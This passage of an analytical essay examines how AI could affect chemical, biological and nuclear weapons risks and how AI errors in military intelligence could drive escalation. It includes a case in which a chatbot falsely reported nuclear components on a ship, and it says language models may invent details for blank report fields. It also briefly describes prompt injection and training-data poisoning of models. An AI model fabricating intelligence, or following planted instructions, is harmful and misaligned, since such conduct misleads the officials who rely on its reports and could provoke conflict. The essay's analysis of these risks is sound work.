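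Expert judgement is a reasonable method for this subject because there are few historical cases to study. It can identify the obstacles that specialists take seriously, but it cannot measure how much time AI would save a real programme. Bajema and Zarka describe agreement with words such as "most" and "a majority" and give no percentages, so readers cannot tell a narrow majority from near unanimity. The respondents answered before the models of 2026 existed, and those with similar training and government contacts may share the same mistakes.

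### A laboratory trial with novices

Experiments can test some of these judgements. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that modelled the production of a virus. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

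Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

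The trial cannot rule out a substantial effect, because so few people finished. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The result is also a reason for caution about expert judgement, because specialists and experienced forecasters in a companion study had predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it.

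None of this is strong evidence about states, because the participants worked alone, with no experienced colleague to point out their mistakes, whereas a state can hire people who have done the work for years. Such people need less help, but they can also make better use of it because, as Hong and colleagues point out, experts can ask more precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. The effect on a state programme could therefore be smaller or larger than the effect on novices, and the trial does not show which.

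### Company risk thresholds

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and Anthropic's tests come closer to a state's situation. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon from start to finish.

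In September 2026 Anthropic treated its model Claude Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold, as a precaution, but concluded that it had not crossed the higher one. The model rarely produced original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, made mistakes that only experts would catch, and gave some figures that turned out to be guesses.

Experts rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2, which means it saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. A split among so few raters leaves a great deal of uncertainty. None of Anthropic's experts has given any model a 4.

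Another exercise is more relevant to a state that lacks specialists. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion said they could not have completed the task without the model. However, the teams only had to write a plan, not make it work in a laboratory.

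In November Anthropic judged that the next version, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

### The case for larger effects

A model can stay below the higher threshold and still be very useful to a state. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called its decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups that wanted to do harm. A state programme that could do in three years what used to take five would gain a great deal, even if it still needed its best scientists.

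The wording of the threshold matters for the same reason. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks companies' policies, says an earlier version covered help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The current test is whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but the new test appears harder to meet, and many state programmes would fit the old description.

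AI has also improved quickly since Bajema and Zarka's survey. They wrote that its role could expand dramatically if models mastered the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology, or began to advance science on their own. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing. This was original science, but it needed no laboratory. Better robots could also weaken the practical barriers by doing some of the work that now requires manual skill.

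There is already evidence that armed groups use AI in place of engineers, although it concerns conventional weapons. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that had used several copies of Claude to write, research and check guidance software for its rocket and missile projects. According to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the context points to the Houthi militia. One of the projects was a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km. The group test-fired a smaller guided rocket, which apparently failed, and asked Claude why within hours. AI did much of the programming, but the group still had to build and test the rocket.

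Company safeguards offer limited protection against a determined state. Anthropic puts strong biology safeguards on the public version of its latest model and gives vetted organisations access to a less restricted version. A state can avoid these safeguards by training its own model or running an open-weight one privately. That model would be less capable, but the state could add classified data that no outside company has.

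The arguments for larger effects are strongest for research and for states with good scientists but few weapons specialists. They are weaker for nuclear weapons, where the main barrier is getting fissile material. None of them shows that AI makes governments want these weapons.

### Radiological weapons

AI probably adds least to programmes for radiological weapons, which Bajema and Zarka do not assess. Software cannot supply the materials for a dirty bomb, and the basic idea has been public for decades. A state with a nuclear industry already has radioactive material but little military reason to spread it, since contamination is hard to control and kills few people quickly. The United States and Iraq both tested radiological weapons in the twentieth century and abandoned them.

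In 2025, Anthropic introduced safeguards that covered radiological weapons as well as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. It described them as a precaution, taken because it could no longer rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. That is not evidence that the model would help a state. A state could gain more by using AI to spread a false story about a dirty bomb than to build one, because much of the harm from such a weapon comes from fear.

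### What governments allege

The US State Department has said in its annual compliance reports that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. It has raised concerns about activities in China and Iran, but has been less definite about them. All four governments deny breaking the ban on biological weapons. Russia in turn makes an unsupported claim that there is an American biological weapons programme in Ukraine. The United States, Germany and the Netherlands have accused Russia of using banned chemical weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine, which Russia denies.

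The clearest public link between AI and a state's weapons establishment comes from OpenAI, which announced in January 2025 that it would put its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory for scientists at the three main US nuclear weapons laboratories. In the announcement, OpenAI listed nuclear security among the purposes but did not say that the models would help design weapons.

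For biological weapons, the closest thing to evidence is a set of five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026. In each, scientists in places where the company does not offer its services used Claude, or tried to, for research that could serve medicine or weapons. Four cases involved state funding or state-linked institutions, and in one a military institute was due to carry out the work. Claude's help varied widely. In one case it was mostly clerical, because safeguards had limited the researcher to weaker models, while in another Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour.

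Anthropic did not name the countries and does not claim that the scientists meant any harm. In one case it noted that international compliance assessments had already raised concerns about the possible use of AI for biological weapons in the same place. But the researcher's stated goal was to develop medicines, and nothing Anthropic published contradicts that. The company also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

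Experts disagreed about what the five cases showed. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for defence against these weapons, told Volz that the cases were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said that nobody could tell from them whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes him pointing out that the US military also studies infectious diseases, to protect its own troops. To judge a project, he would want to know the scientist's publication record, the institution's affiliations, who funded the work and whether the country had an active weapons programme.

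Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better than Weber's. Weber may know more than he can say in public, but the cases do not establish his claims about them.

### How suspicion can lead to new weapons

Biological research is easy to suspect because defensive and offensive work look alike. Developing a vaccine may require studying what makes a germ dangerous, and so would developing a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive work but has no inspectors. Even the staff may not know what their research is for. Biopreparat, which ran much of the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, and Anthropic notes that most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

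Secrecy is also weak evidence of a weapons programme. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's cases hid their location or used intermediaries, but Koblentz told Gounder that they may simply have wanted the best tools for their careers. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 of 1,000 laboratories work on weapons and all 10 hide their use of AI, while a fifth of the other 990 hide it because the service is blocked in their countries. Only 10 of the 208 secretive laboratories, or about 5%, would then be working on weapons.

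AI can make a real weapons programme harder to find. Work done on a computer doesn't require a new building that satellites could photograph, and automation reduces the number of people who might reveal the programme. Bajema and Zarka expect that AI, combined with robotics and other new manufacturing methods, could also reduce the space needed for nuclear production and help a state avoid detection.

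The same changes make it easier to accuse a rival falsely, because the accuser can point to real AI projects in the rival's laboratories. The accused government would find it hard to disprove the allegation, since opening its laboratories would not reveal what its scientists had done on a computer.

A government that puts the chance of a rival weapons programme at 5% may still decide that it cannot ignore the possibility. It might expand its own defensive research, move some of it to military laboratories and classify the results. This would look to the rival like preparation for an attack, and the rival might respond in the same way. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each side makes itself less safe by trying to protect itself. Either government could decide that it needed a weapon of its own, even if neither had wanted one at the start.

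Bajema and Zarka list "arms race dynamics and perception gaps" among the forces pushing AI into nuclear weapons programmes, and the revival of state programmes among the forces affecting biological and chemical weapons. They do not explain how one government's suspicion leads another to arm. No state is publicly known to have started a weapons programme because it feared a rival's use of AI, so this part of the argument is based on reasoning and older history.

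That history includes a case in which disinformation may have encouraged a real programme. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing the convention in 1972. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued that US intelligence had used double agents to make Moscow believe that the American programme was continuing in secret. Nobody has established how much this influenced Soviet leaders, who had other reasons to distrust Washington.

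## AI errors and planted falsehoods in military intelligence

Software can lead a government to wrongly believe that a rival is moving weapons material, even when nobody is trying to deceive it. This appears to have happened in the spring of 2026, when US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran.

### The Chinese ship

CNN made the episode public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which cited four unnamed people familiar with it. Neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's requests for comment, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

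An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest (its cargo list). The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly answered that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The obvious check was to compare that answer with the manifest and the intercepts. This would have shown whether anything in the records supported the answer, but it might not have settled what was on board, because a manifest can be vague or false. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which records it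 could search or how often it makes such mistakes.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Readers of such a report normally assume that someone has weighed the sources. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American analysts, requires them to describe how reliable their sources are and to separate evidence from their own judgement. The report should therefore have made clear that a chatbot had identified the cargo, but it apparently did not, since officials learned about the AI only when they looked more closely.

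The report circulated within the military, and each office that received it could have asked for the original evidence. Instead, commanders started preparing to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's account, in which two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Officials then went back to the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

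Many other outlets repeated the story, but they took it from CNN, so their articles do not confirm it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* mistakenly credits a special operations analyst with discovering the AI's role. In CNN's account, the analyst wrote the report and officials discovered the problem.

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the incident could have led to human extinction while the technology industry worried about AI that acts against its makers' wishes. He is right that the model caused harm under direct human supervision. But the evidence shows only that the United States came close to boarding a ship, and a nuclear war would have required many more decisions by both governments.

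American intelligence made a similar mistake in 1993 without using a chatbot. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US warships and aircraft followed the ship, which waited in international waters for about three weeks. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port, with American experts present, and found none of the chemicals. China demanded an apology, and Washington refused. The dispute was bitter, but the two governments had weeks to arrange an inspection.

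Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, responded to the 2026 case within days. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to investigate. They also asked whether the government had kept other serious failures secret. Their letter relied on press reports, so it does not confirm CNN's account either.

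The senators also cited the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans instead. Both explanations may be partly correct, because software can pass on an old error but people are responsible for keeping the data current. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI work, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

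### How one mistake becomes several reports

A standard report has fields for details such as the component, the supplier and the destination. If a detail is unknown, a language model may invent it, whereas an analyst would leave the field blank.

Automation bias makes readers less likely to question the result. In an experiment that the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues published in 1999, students monitored a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it were more likely to miss the event than students who worked without it. They also followed the aid's wrong advice when it contradicted instruments they had been told were completely reliable.

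More experience with AI may help people judge when to trust it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, people with a little experience trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. Most participants were not soldiers, and no lives depended on their answers.

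Real crews have made such errors under pressure. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a returning British Tornado aircraft for an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the system's classification and fired, killing both airmen. A human formally controlled the weapon, but this did little good because the crew had neither the time nor the independent information to question the classification.

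The evidence behind an intelligence report can disappear as people summarise it. In a hypothetical case, an intercepted message mentions valves. A chatbot notes that uranium enrichment plants use valves of that kind, an analyst writes "probable enrichment components", and a commander's briefing refers to a nuclear cargo. Each version might seem a fair summary of the previous one, but the commander can no longer tell from the briefing that the only evidence was a message about valves.

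Several reports can also rest on one falsehood. Before the 2003 invasion, an Iraqi in Germany code-named Curveball claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. US military intelligence distributed almost 100 reports based on his statements. A presidential commission later found that the case for the laboratories had depended almost entirely on Curveball, who had made the story up. Another informant seemed to support him. American officials had already identified that informant as a fabricator, but Colin Powell still used the informant's claim in his speech to the United Nations, because nobody had connected the warning to the informant's report.

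AI could make this problem worse by rewriting one claim in several styles, so that the copies no longer look alike. A chatbot that searches past reports may also treat text that AI generated earlier as new evidence. Two models from different companies are not fully independent either, since they may have been trained on much of the same text and may be processing the same intercept.

### How much a warning should count

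A calculation shows why independence matters so much. Suppose that one cargo in 10,000 contains nuclear weapons components, and that a screening tool flags 95% of those cargoes and 1% of the others. If it screens a million cargoes, it will flag 95 of the 100 that contain components and 9,999 of the 999,900 that don't. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged cargoes, or about 0.9%, contain components.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the same result. The odds before the flag are 1 to 9,999. A flag is 95 times as likely for a real cargo as for an innocent one (95% divided by 1%), so it multiplies the odds by 95, giving about 1 to 105. A flag from a second tool multiplies the odds by 95 again only if the two tools' errors are independent.

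| Evidence about the cargo | Real cargoes left | Innocent cargoes left | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| One flag | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| One flag and a report that copies it | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two flags, where the second tool repeats half of the first tool's false alarms | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Two independent flags | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Three independent flags | 86 | 1 | 99% |

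Even after two independent flags, the claim is still slightly more likely to be false than true. A copied report doesn't change those odds, however official it looks, and a second tool that shares many of the first tool's errors changes them only a little.

Analysts do not choose ships at random. If other intelligence had already raised the chance for a particular ship to 1 in 100, a single flag from the same tool would raise it to about 49%. In November 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal, US special forces boarded a ship carrying military-related goods from China to Iran, so a suspicious cargo in 2026 was plausible. The calculation shows that officers who receive a flag need to know how likely the claim was beforehand and whether their sources are separate, not that they should ignore the flag. A polished report can hide this information.

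### Material that an adversary planted

None of the accounts suggests that an adversary tricked the chatbot in the ship case. Nobody designs an accidental error to deceive, so a different method of checking will often expose it. An adversary who plants a falsehood can choose one that the victim already half believes, release it when time is short, and place supporting evidence where the victim is likely to check. The second flag in the calculation provides no further confirmation if the same adversary produced the evidence behind both flags.

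One way to plant falsehoods in military intelligence is to fake sensor data. In June 2021, ship-tracking data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but webcams showed both ships in port in Odesa. Someone had faked signals from the automatic identification system, which uses transponders to broadcast ships' positions. Nobody has publicly proved who did it. People could expose the fake because the webcams did not rely on transponders.

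AI tools that depend on public data are vulnerable to the same trick. Schuler reports that Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked user who had used Claude to help build software for tracking US naval forces. The resulting material included transponder identifiers for ships and aircraft, and searches for commercial satellite images. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Chinese company, Jing'an, that claims to have followed more than 100 US warships and recorded over 100,000 military movements in a few days by comparing ship and flight data. It also claims to have tracked B-52 bombers, a type that can carry nuclear weapons. American officials doubt that Chinese firms can penetrate stealth communications, but even an ordinary tracking service could cause alarm if someone faked a bomber's position.

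A forger can also plant documents. Before the Iraq war, forged papers about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger reached several Western intelligence services. The IAEA obtained copies in early 2003 and quickly recognised them as fakes, partly because of wrong names and dates. Language models could now help intelligence services find such mistakes, but could also help forgers avoid them.

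Some attacks target the model itself. An adversary can hide instructions in a web page or file, and a model that reads it may follow them instead of the analyst's request. An adversary can also corrupt a model during training. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever they encountered a certain phrase. Those models were small by current standards, and making a model misidentify one kind of cargo without anyone noticing would be harder.

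When an AI tool makes a mistake, engineers need to fix or withdraw it, but if an adversary caused the mistake through deception, counterintelligence officers also need to find out what else the adversary planted. A government that blames a rival for its own software's mistake may retaliate for an attack that never took place.

### Where false data could affect nuclear forces

On 10 February 2026, more than 60 people from government, industry, research and philanthropy met in Washington to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion and lists eight ways AI could serve nuclear forces. Participants thought research might be less risky and decision support could carry extreme risks. The other levels of harm in the table are judgements based on how directly and quickly an error could affect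 the use of a weapon.

| Function | Possible use of AI | What false data could cause | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Simulating nuclear explosions and ageing weapons | A wrong estimate that scientists have months to find | Lower |
| Situation monitoring | Combining sensor data, including warnings of missile launches | A warning of an attack that is not happening, or no warning of a real one | Very high |
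| Decision-making | Advising commanders or the president | Bad advice with only minutes to question it | Very high |
| Planning | Drafting and checking war plans and targeting procedures | A wrong target that nobody notices until a war | High |
| Communications | Routing messages and finding new paths around damage | A lost, delayed or misdirected order | High |
| Diagnostics and maintenance | Predicting equipment failures | A missed fault or an unnecessary repair | Lower |
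| Force management | Training, logistics and deployments | A needless movement of forces that alarms a rival | Moderate |
| Force direction | Anything from more reliable communications to automated launch | At the extreme, a launch that no human has checked | Very high at the extreme |

The most dangerous combination would be false data in situation monitoring followed by AI advice on how to respond. A leader might then see a warning, an assessment and a recommendation that appeared to agree, although the assessment and recommendation depended entirely on the warning. This is the same problem as the copied report in the cargo example, but the leader would have less time to notice it. Fully automated launch would be worse still, but a falsehood could influence a launch decision even if a human always gave the final order.

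One participant at the roundtable argued that slower human channels, including diplomatic contact with a rival, give governments time to calm a crisis. Faster software removes some of that time unless commanders use the minutes they save for checking. The Federation of American Scientists also warns of "function creep", in which a tool approved for a modest task gradually takes on more sensitive ones. A program that started by sorting satellite images could end up recommending targets without anyone formally deciding that it should.

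### What four countries have disclosed

Governments reveal little about their nuclear command systems, so public evidence cannot support a reliable ranking of who uses the most AI.

The United States has disclosed the most. Participants in the Washington roundtable said that AI is already part of some components of American NC3. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI could help leaders make decisions but should never make decisions for them. The Pentagon is also spreading AI through the rest of the military. The Jerusalem Post reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy in January 2026 to speed up adoption, with a memo promising to put leading models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel". Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, and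 Schuler says there is no single standard for verifying what AI produces. None of this shows that a chatbot interprets missile warnings, but nuclear commanders also read ordinary intelligence reports, which could contain AI errors.

Much of the evidence on China concerns faster warning rather than AI. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military, China's early-warning satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. The Pentagon believes China wants to be able to launch its own missiles before incoming ones land. Chinese military researchers have published work on AI for recognising targets and supporting commanders, but China has not disclosed whether such software handles nuclear warnings. If it does, an error would matter more under a policy of launching on warning than under China's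 traditional approach of absorbing an attack before retaliating.

India has promoted AI for conventional forces, surveillance and logistics. In October 2025 an Indian general said the army had used AI tools to combine intelligence during that year's fighting with Pakistan. There is no public evidence that India uses AI in its nuclear command. India's official doctrine is to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, which should give its leaders more time to check a warning. That benefit depends on leaders following the doctrine in a crisis and believing that their weapons would survive a first attack.

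Russia inherited from the Soviet Union a partly automated retaliation system that did not depend on modern AI. Russia has also developed Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone designed to travel long distances, and announced in 2014 that armed robots would help guard missile bases. These projects show an interest in automation but give almost no information about who or what interprets the country's early-warning data today.

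### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and soon reported four more. Relations between the two countries were exceptionally tense because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of missile engines.

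Petrov later gave several reasons for his doubt. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, because a handful would leave the Soviet Union able to strike back. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar had detected no missiles, although they would have taken several more minutes to come within its range. He said he had never been certain the alarm was false and put the odds at about even.

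The five alarms all came from the same satellite system and had the same cause, so they were not five independent pieces of evidence. Petrov drew on knowledge from outside the system about how an enemy would probably attack and how far to trust the equipment. A program trained on sensor readings would not have had that knowledge unless its designers had thought to include it.

Popular accounts often overstate Petrov's role by crediting him with preventing a nuclear war single-handedly. He could not order a launch, and his superiors might have waited for the radar or reached the same conclusion themselves. Much of the story also depends on what he remembered years later. The case does establish that a warning system reported an attack with high confidence, and that a human who had reasons to doubt it gave his commanders a correct assessment.

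Human doubt can also be wrong. On 7 December 1941, two American soldiers at a radar station in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft approaching. The officer they telephoned assumed these were American bombers due that morning and told them not to worry. They were Japanese aircraft on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. The officer had also relied on information other than the radar data, and this time it misled him. Doubt is more useful when people respond to it by looking for separate evidence.

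In November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live screens of the North American air-defence command. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, and ruled out an attack within minutes. Fighter aircraft had already taken off by then. Checking the screens more carefully would have done little good, because the false data came from a scenario designed to resemble a real attack.

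### How AI could reduce errors

People are poor at some of the reasoning that warning systems require. In 1978 researchers told 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a test for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test wrongly flagged 5% of healthy people, and the researchers asked how likely someone with a positive result was to be ill. The answer is about 2%, but only 11 people got it right, and nearly half said 95%. Software can do this calculation correctly every time if someone gives it sound estimates.

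AI can also monitor more sensors than a tired officer can. Participants in the Washington roundtable thought it could improve how armed forces process and analyse surveillance data, even though using it to combine early-warning data might raise the risk of an accidental error. A program could compare satellite and radar data on the time, heat and path of a suspected launch, and flag any discrepancies. In 1983 such a program might have recognised that the sun was in the right position to cause a reflection, but its engineers would have needed to foresee the problem or have examples of it. Nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train and test the system partly on simulations.

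Combining sensors also involves a trade-off. If two independent sensors each had the same accuracy as the cargo-screening tool, and the system sounded an alarm only when both detected a missile, false alarms would fall from 1% to 0.01% of harmless readings, but the share of real missiles detected would fall from 95% to about 90%. AI may improve both figures by making better use of the data, but it cannot determine how many false alarms a government should accept to avoid missing a real attack, which is a political and military choice.

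In ordinary intelligence work, AI could help most by challenging reports. A separate program might trace each statement to its original document, flag that three reports depend on one intercept, or compare a ship's supposed cargo with its recent ports and past voyages. Feng quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who recommends the old intelligence practice of checking information against multiple sources. Software could speed up that practice, but analysts would still need access to the original records, because a second chatbot that sees only the finished report may approve it just because it is well written.

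No public trial appears to have tested whether AI judges real missile warnings better than trained officers do. The case for using AI is stronger in work where people can check the result afterwards, such as maintenance or finding contradictions in a cargo report. A program that wrongly questions a report about a ship might delay a boarding by an hour, but the same mistake about a real missile attack could use up most of the time leaders have to respond.

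## How false information could lead to nuclear escalation

A false report becomes more dangerous when a government moves its forces in response. A rival can see the forces but not the report, so it may mistake a precaution for the start of an attack and take precautions of its own. Governments have put forces on alert because they believed false reports, but no publicly known case has led to the use of a nuclear weapon.

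| Step | What must hold | What usually breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| An official believes the report, or fears it may be true | The report arrives before a denial or a check | Other sources contradict it |
| Forces move or go on alert | Waiting looks riskier than acting | Officials hold forces back until they have checked |
| The rival sees the movement but not the reason | Satellites or spies detect it, and nobody explains it convincingly | A credible explanation, or a movement too small to notice |
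| The rival treats it as preparation and moves its own forces | Its leaders already expect the worst | Someone decides not to respond in kind |
| A leader attacks, and eventually uses a nuclear weapon | Striking first looks better than waiting | Fear of retaliation, and confidence that enough weapons would survive an attack |

Each military response to false information can make that information seem more credible. If a forged video leads one state to disperse its bombers, its rival may put its missiles on alert, and the first state will then have genuine satellite images of this. Exposing the forgery at that stage would not take the missiles off alert or remove the fear they cause.

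### Herbert Lin's argument

Herbert Lin of Stanford University argues that AI could make several of these steps more likely at once. His March 2026 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, covers lies as well as provocative language, distractions and statements that are true but misleading, all of which can raise the risk. Language models let more people produce such material, in enormous volumes and with little expertise.

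Lin, as quoted by Drollette, expects AI to increase disinformation, overload analysts, shorten the time for decisions and exploit weaknesses in people and institutions. These effects reinforce one another. If a military watch centre receives 300 items an hour but can check only 200, it has a backlog of 600 after six hours, and a new item would wait three hours if the staff took everything in order. In practice they would check the most urgent items first, but a forger can make an item look urgent. Institutions are also vulnerable because an officer who passes on a false alarm usually gets into less trouble than one who holds back a real warning.

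In an excerpt published as a Genetic Literacy Project *Viewpoint*, Lin also argues that synthetic content often influences early assessments and crisis briefings more than traditional intelligence does. The public record does not support that. In 2022, Western governments rejected Russia's dirty bomb claims within a day, and the 2026 report about a Chinese ship did not hold up once officials checked the original intelligence.

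His more general concern has support inside the armed forces. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces as head of US Strategic Command, told a 2026 intelligence conference that adversaries could use AI in ways that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks". The admiral's remark, quoted in a sponsored article in Breaking Defense (2026), also covered cyberattacks and targeting.

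Lin illustrates his argument with three hypothetical crises: one involving Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a crisis in Europe triggered by a NATO exercise (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Such scenarios can show how escalation might happen, but not how likely it is.

### Believing the report

In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The Israeli defence ministry said the story was fictitious, and the matter ended there. James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, recounts the episode in a 2021 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The hoax fooled a minister without AI, but he had little reason to do more than post a threat because the two countries were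 far apart and had no crisis under way.

Impostors can now use AI to approach officials directly. In 2025 someone used an AI imitation of the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to seek information from his counterparts. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, but American officials said the attempts had failed. Baig cites the case as a warning for people with access to nuclear controls.

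Sceptics can fairly reply that a president has much better sources than a website or voice message. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations describes how American officials would try to verify a warning of an attack. They might check satellite data on known military sites, recent statements by foreign leaders, social media and foreign news. To be believed, a forged video would have to avoid clearly contradicting any of these sources.

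But one forger could supply several of those sources, and officials would still have to decide which material to pass to the president and how to present it. Dumbacher also worries that the president can bypass this process, because Donald Trump sees deepfakes on his own phone and sometimes reposts them. His reposts show that synthetic media can reach a head of state before any analyst has looked at it, though they do not show that he believes what he reposts.

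### Moving forces as a precaution

Leaders do not have to believe a report to act on it. Suppose commanders think that losing a bomber base to a surprise attack would be 50 times as bad as dispersing the bombers unnecessarily. Dispersal then looks worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above about 2%. A forger would only have to raise their estimate from 1% to 3%, which is much easier than convincing them that an attack is coming. Dispersal looks less worthwhile if commanders also consider that it could frighten the other side, but in a crisis their own vulnerability may seem more pressing.

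In November 2022, a false report helped prompt Poland, a NATO member, to raise the readiness of some military units as a precaution. AI is not known to have been involved. After a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, the Associated Press reported, citing an American intelligence official, that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Within hours, President Biden said the missile's trajectory made it unlikely that it had come from Russia. By the next day, Polish and NATO leaders thought it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile, and the Associated Press withdrew its story.

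The Polish government was responding to a real explosion and two deaths as well as to the news report. The case ended well partly because the allies had tracked the missile themselves and because they waited. It supports the sceptics' view that governments usually check before they attack, but it also shows that they may raise military readiness before they finish checking.

### Seeing the movement but not the reason

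A precaution alarms a rival only if the rival detects it. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a bear on the fence, mistaking it for an intruder. According to the political scientist Scott Sagan, a wiring error then set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots headed for the runway in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped them before take-off. The Soviet Union apparently never noticed, so it could not have mistaken the fighters' movement for the start of an attack.

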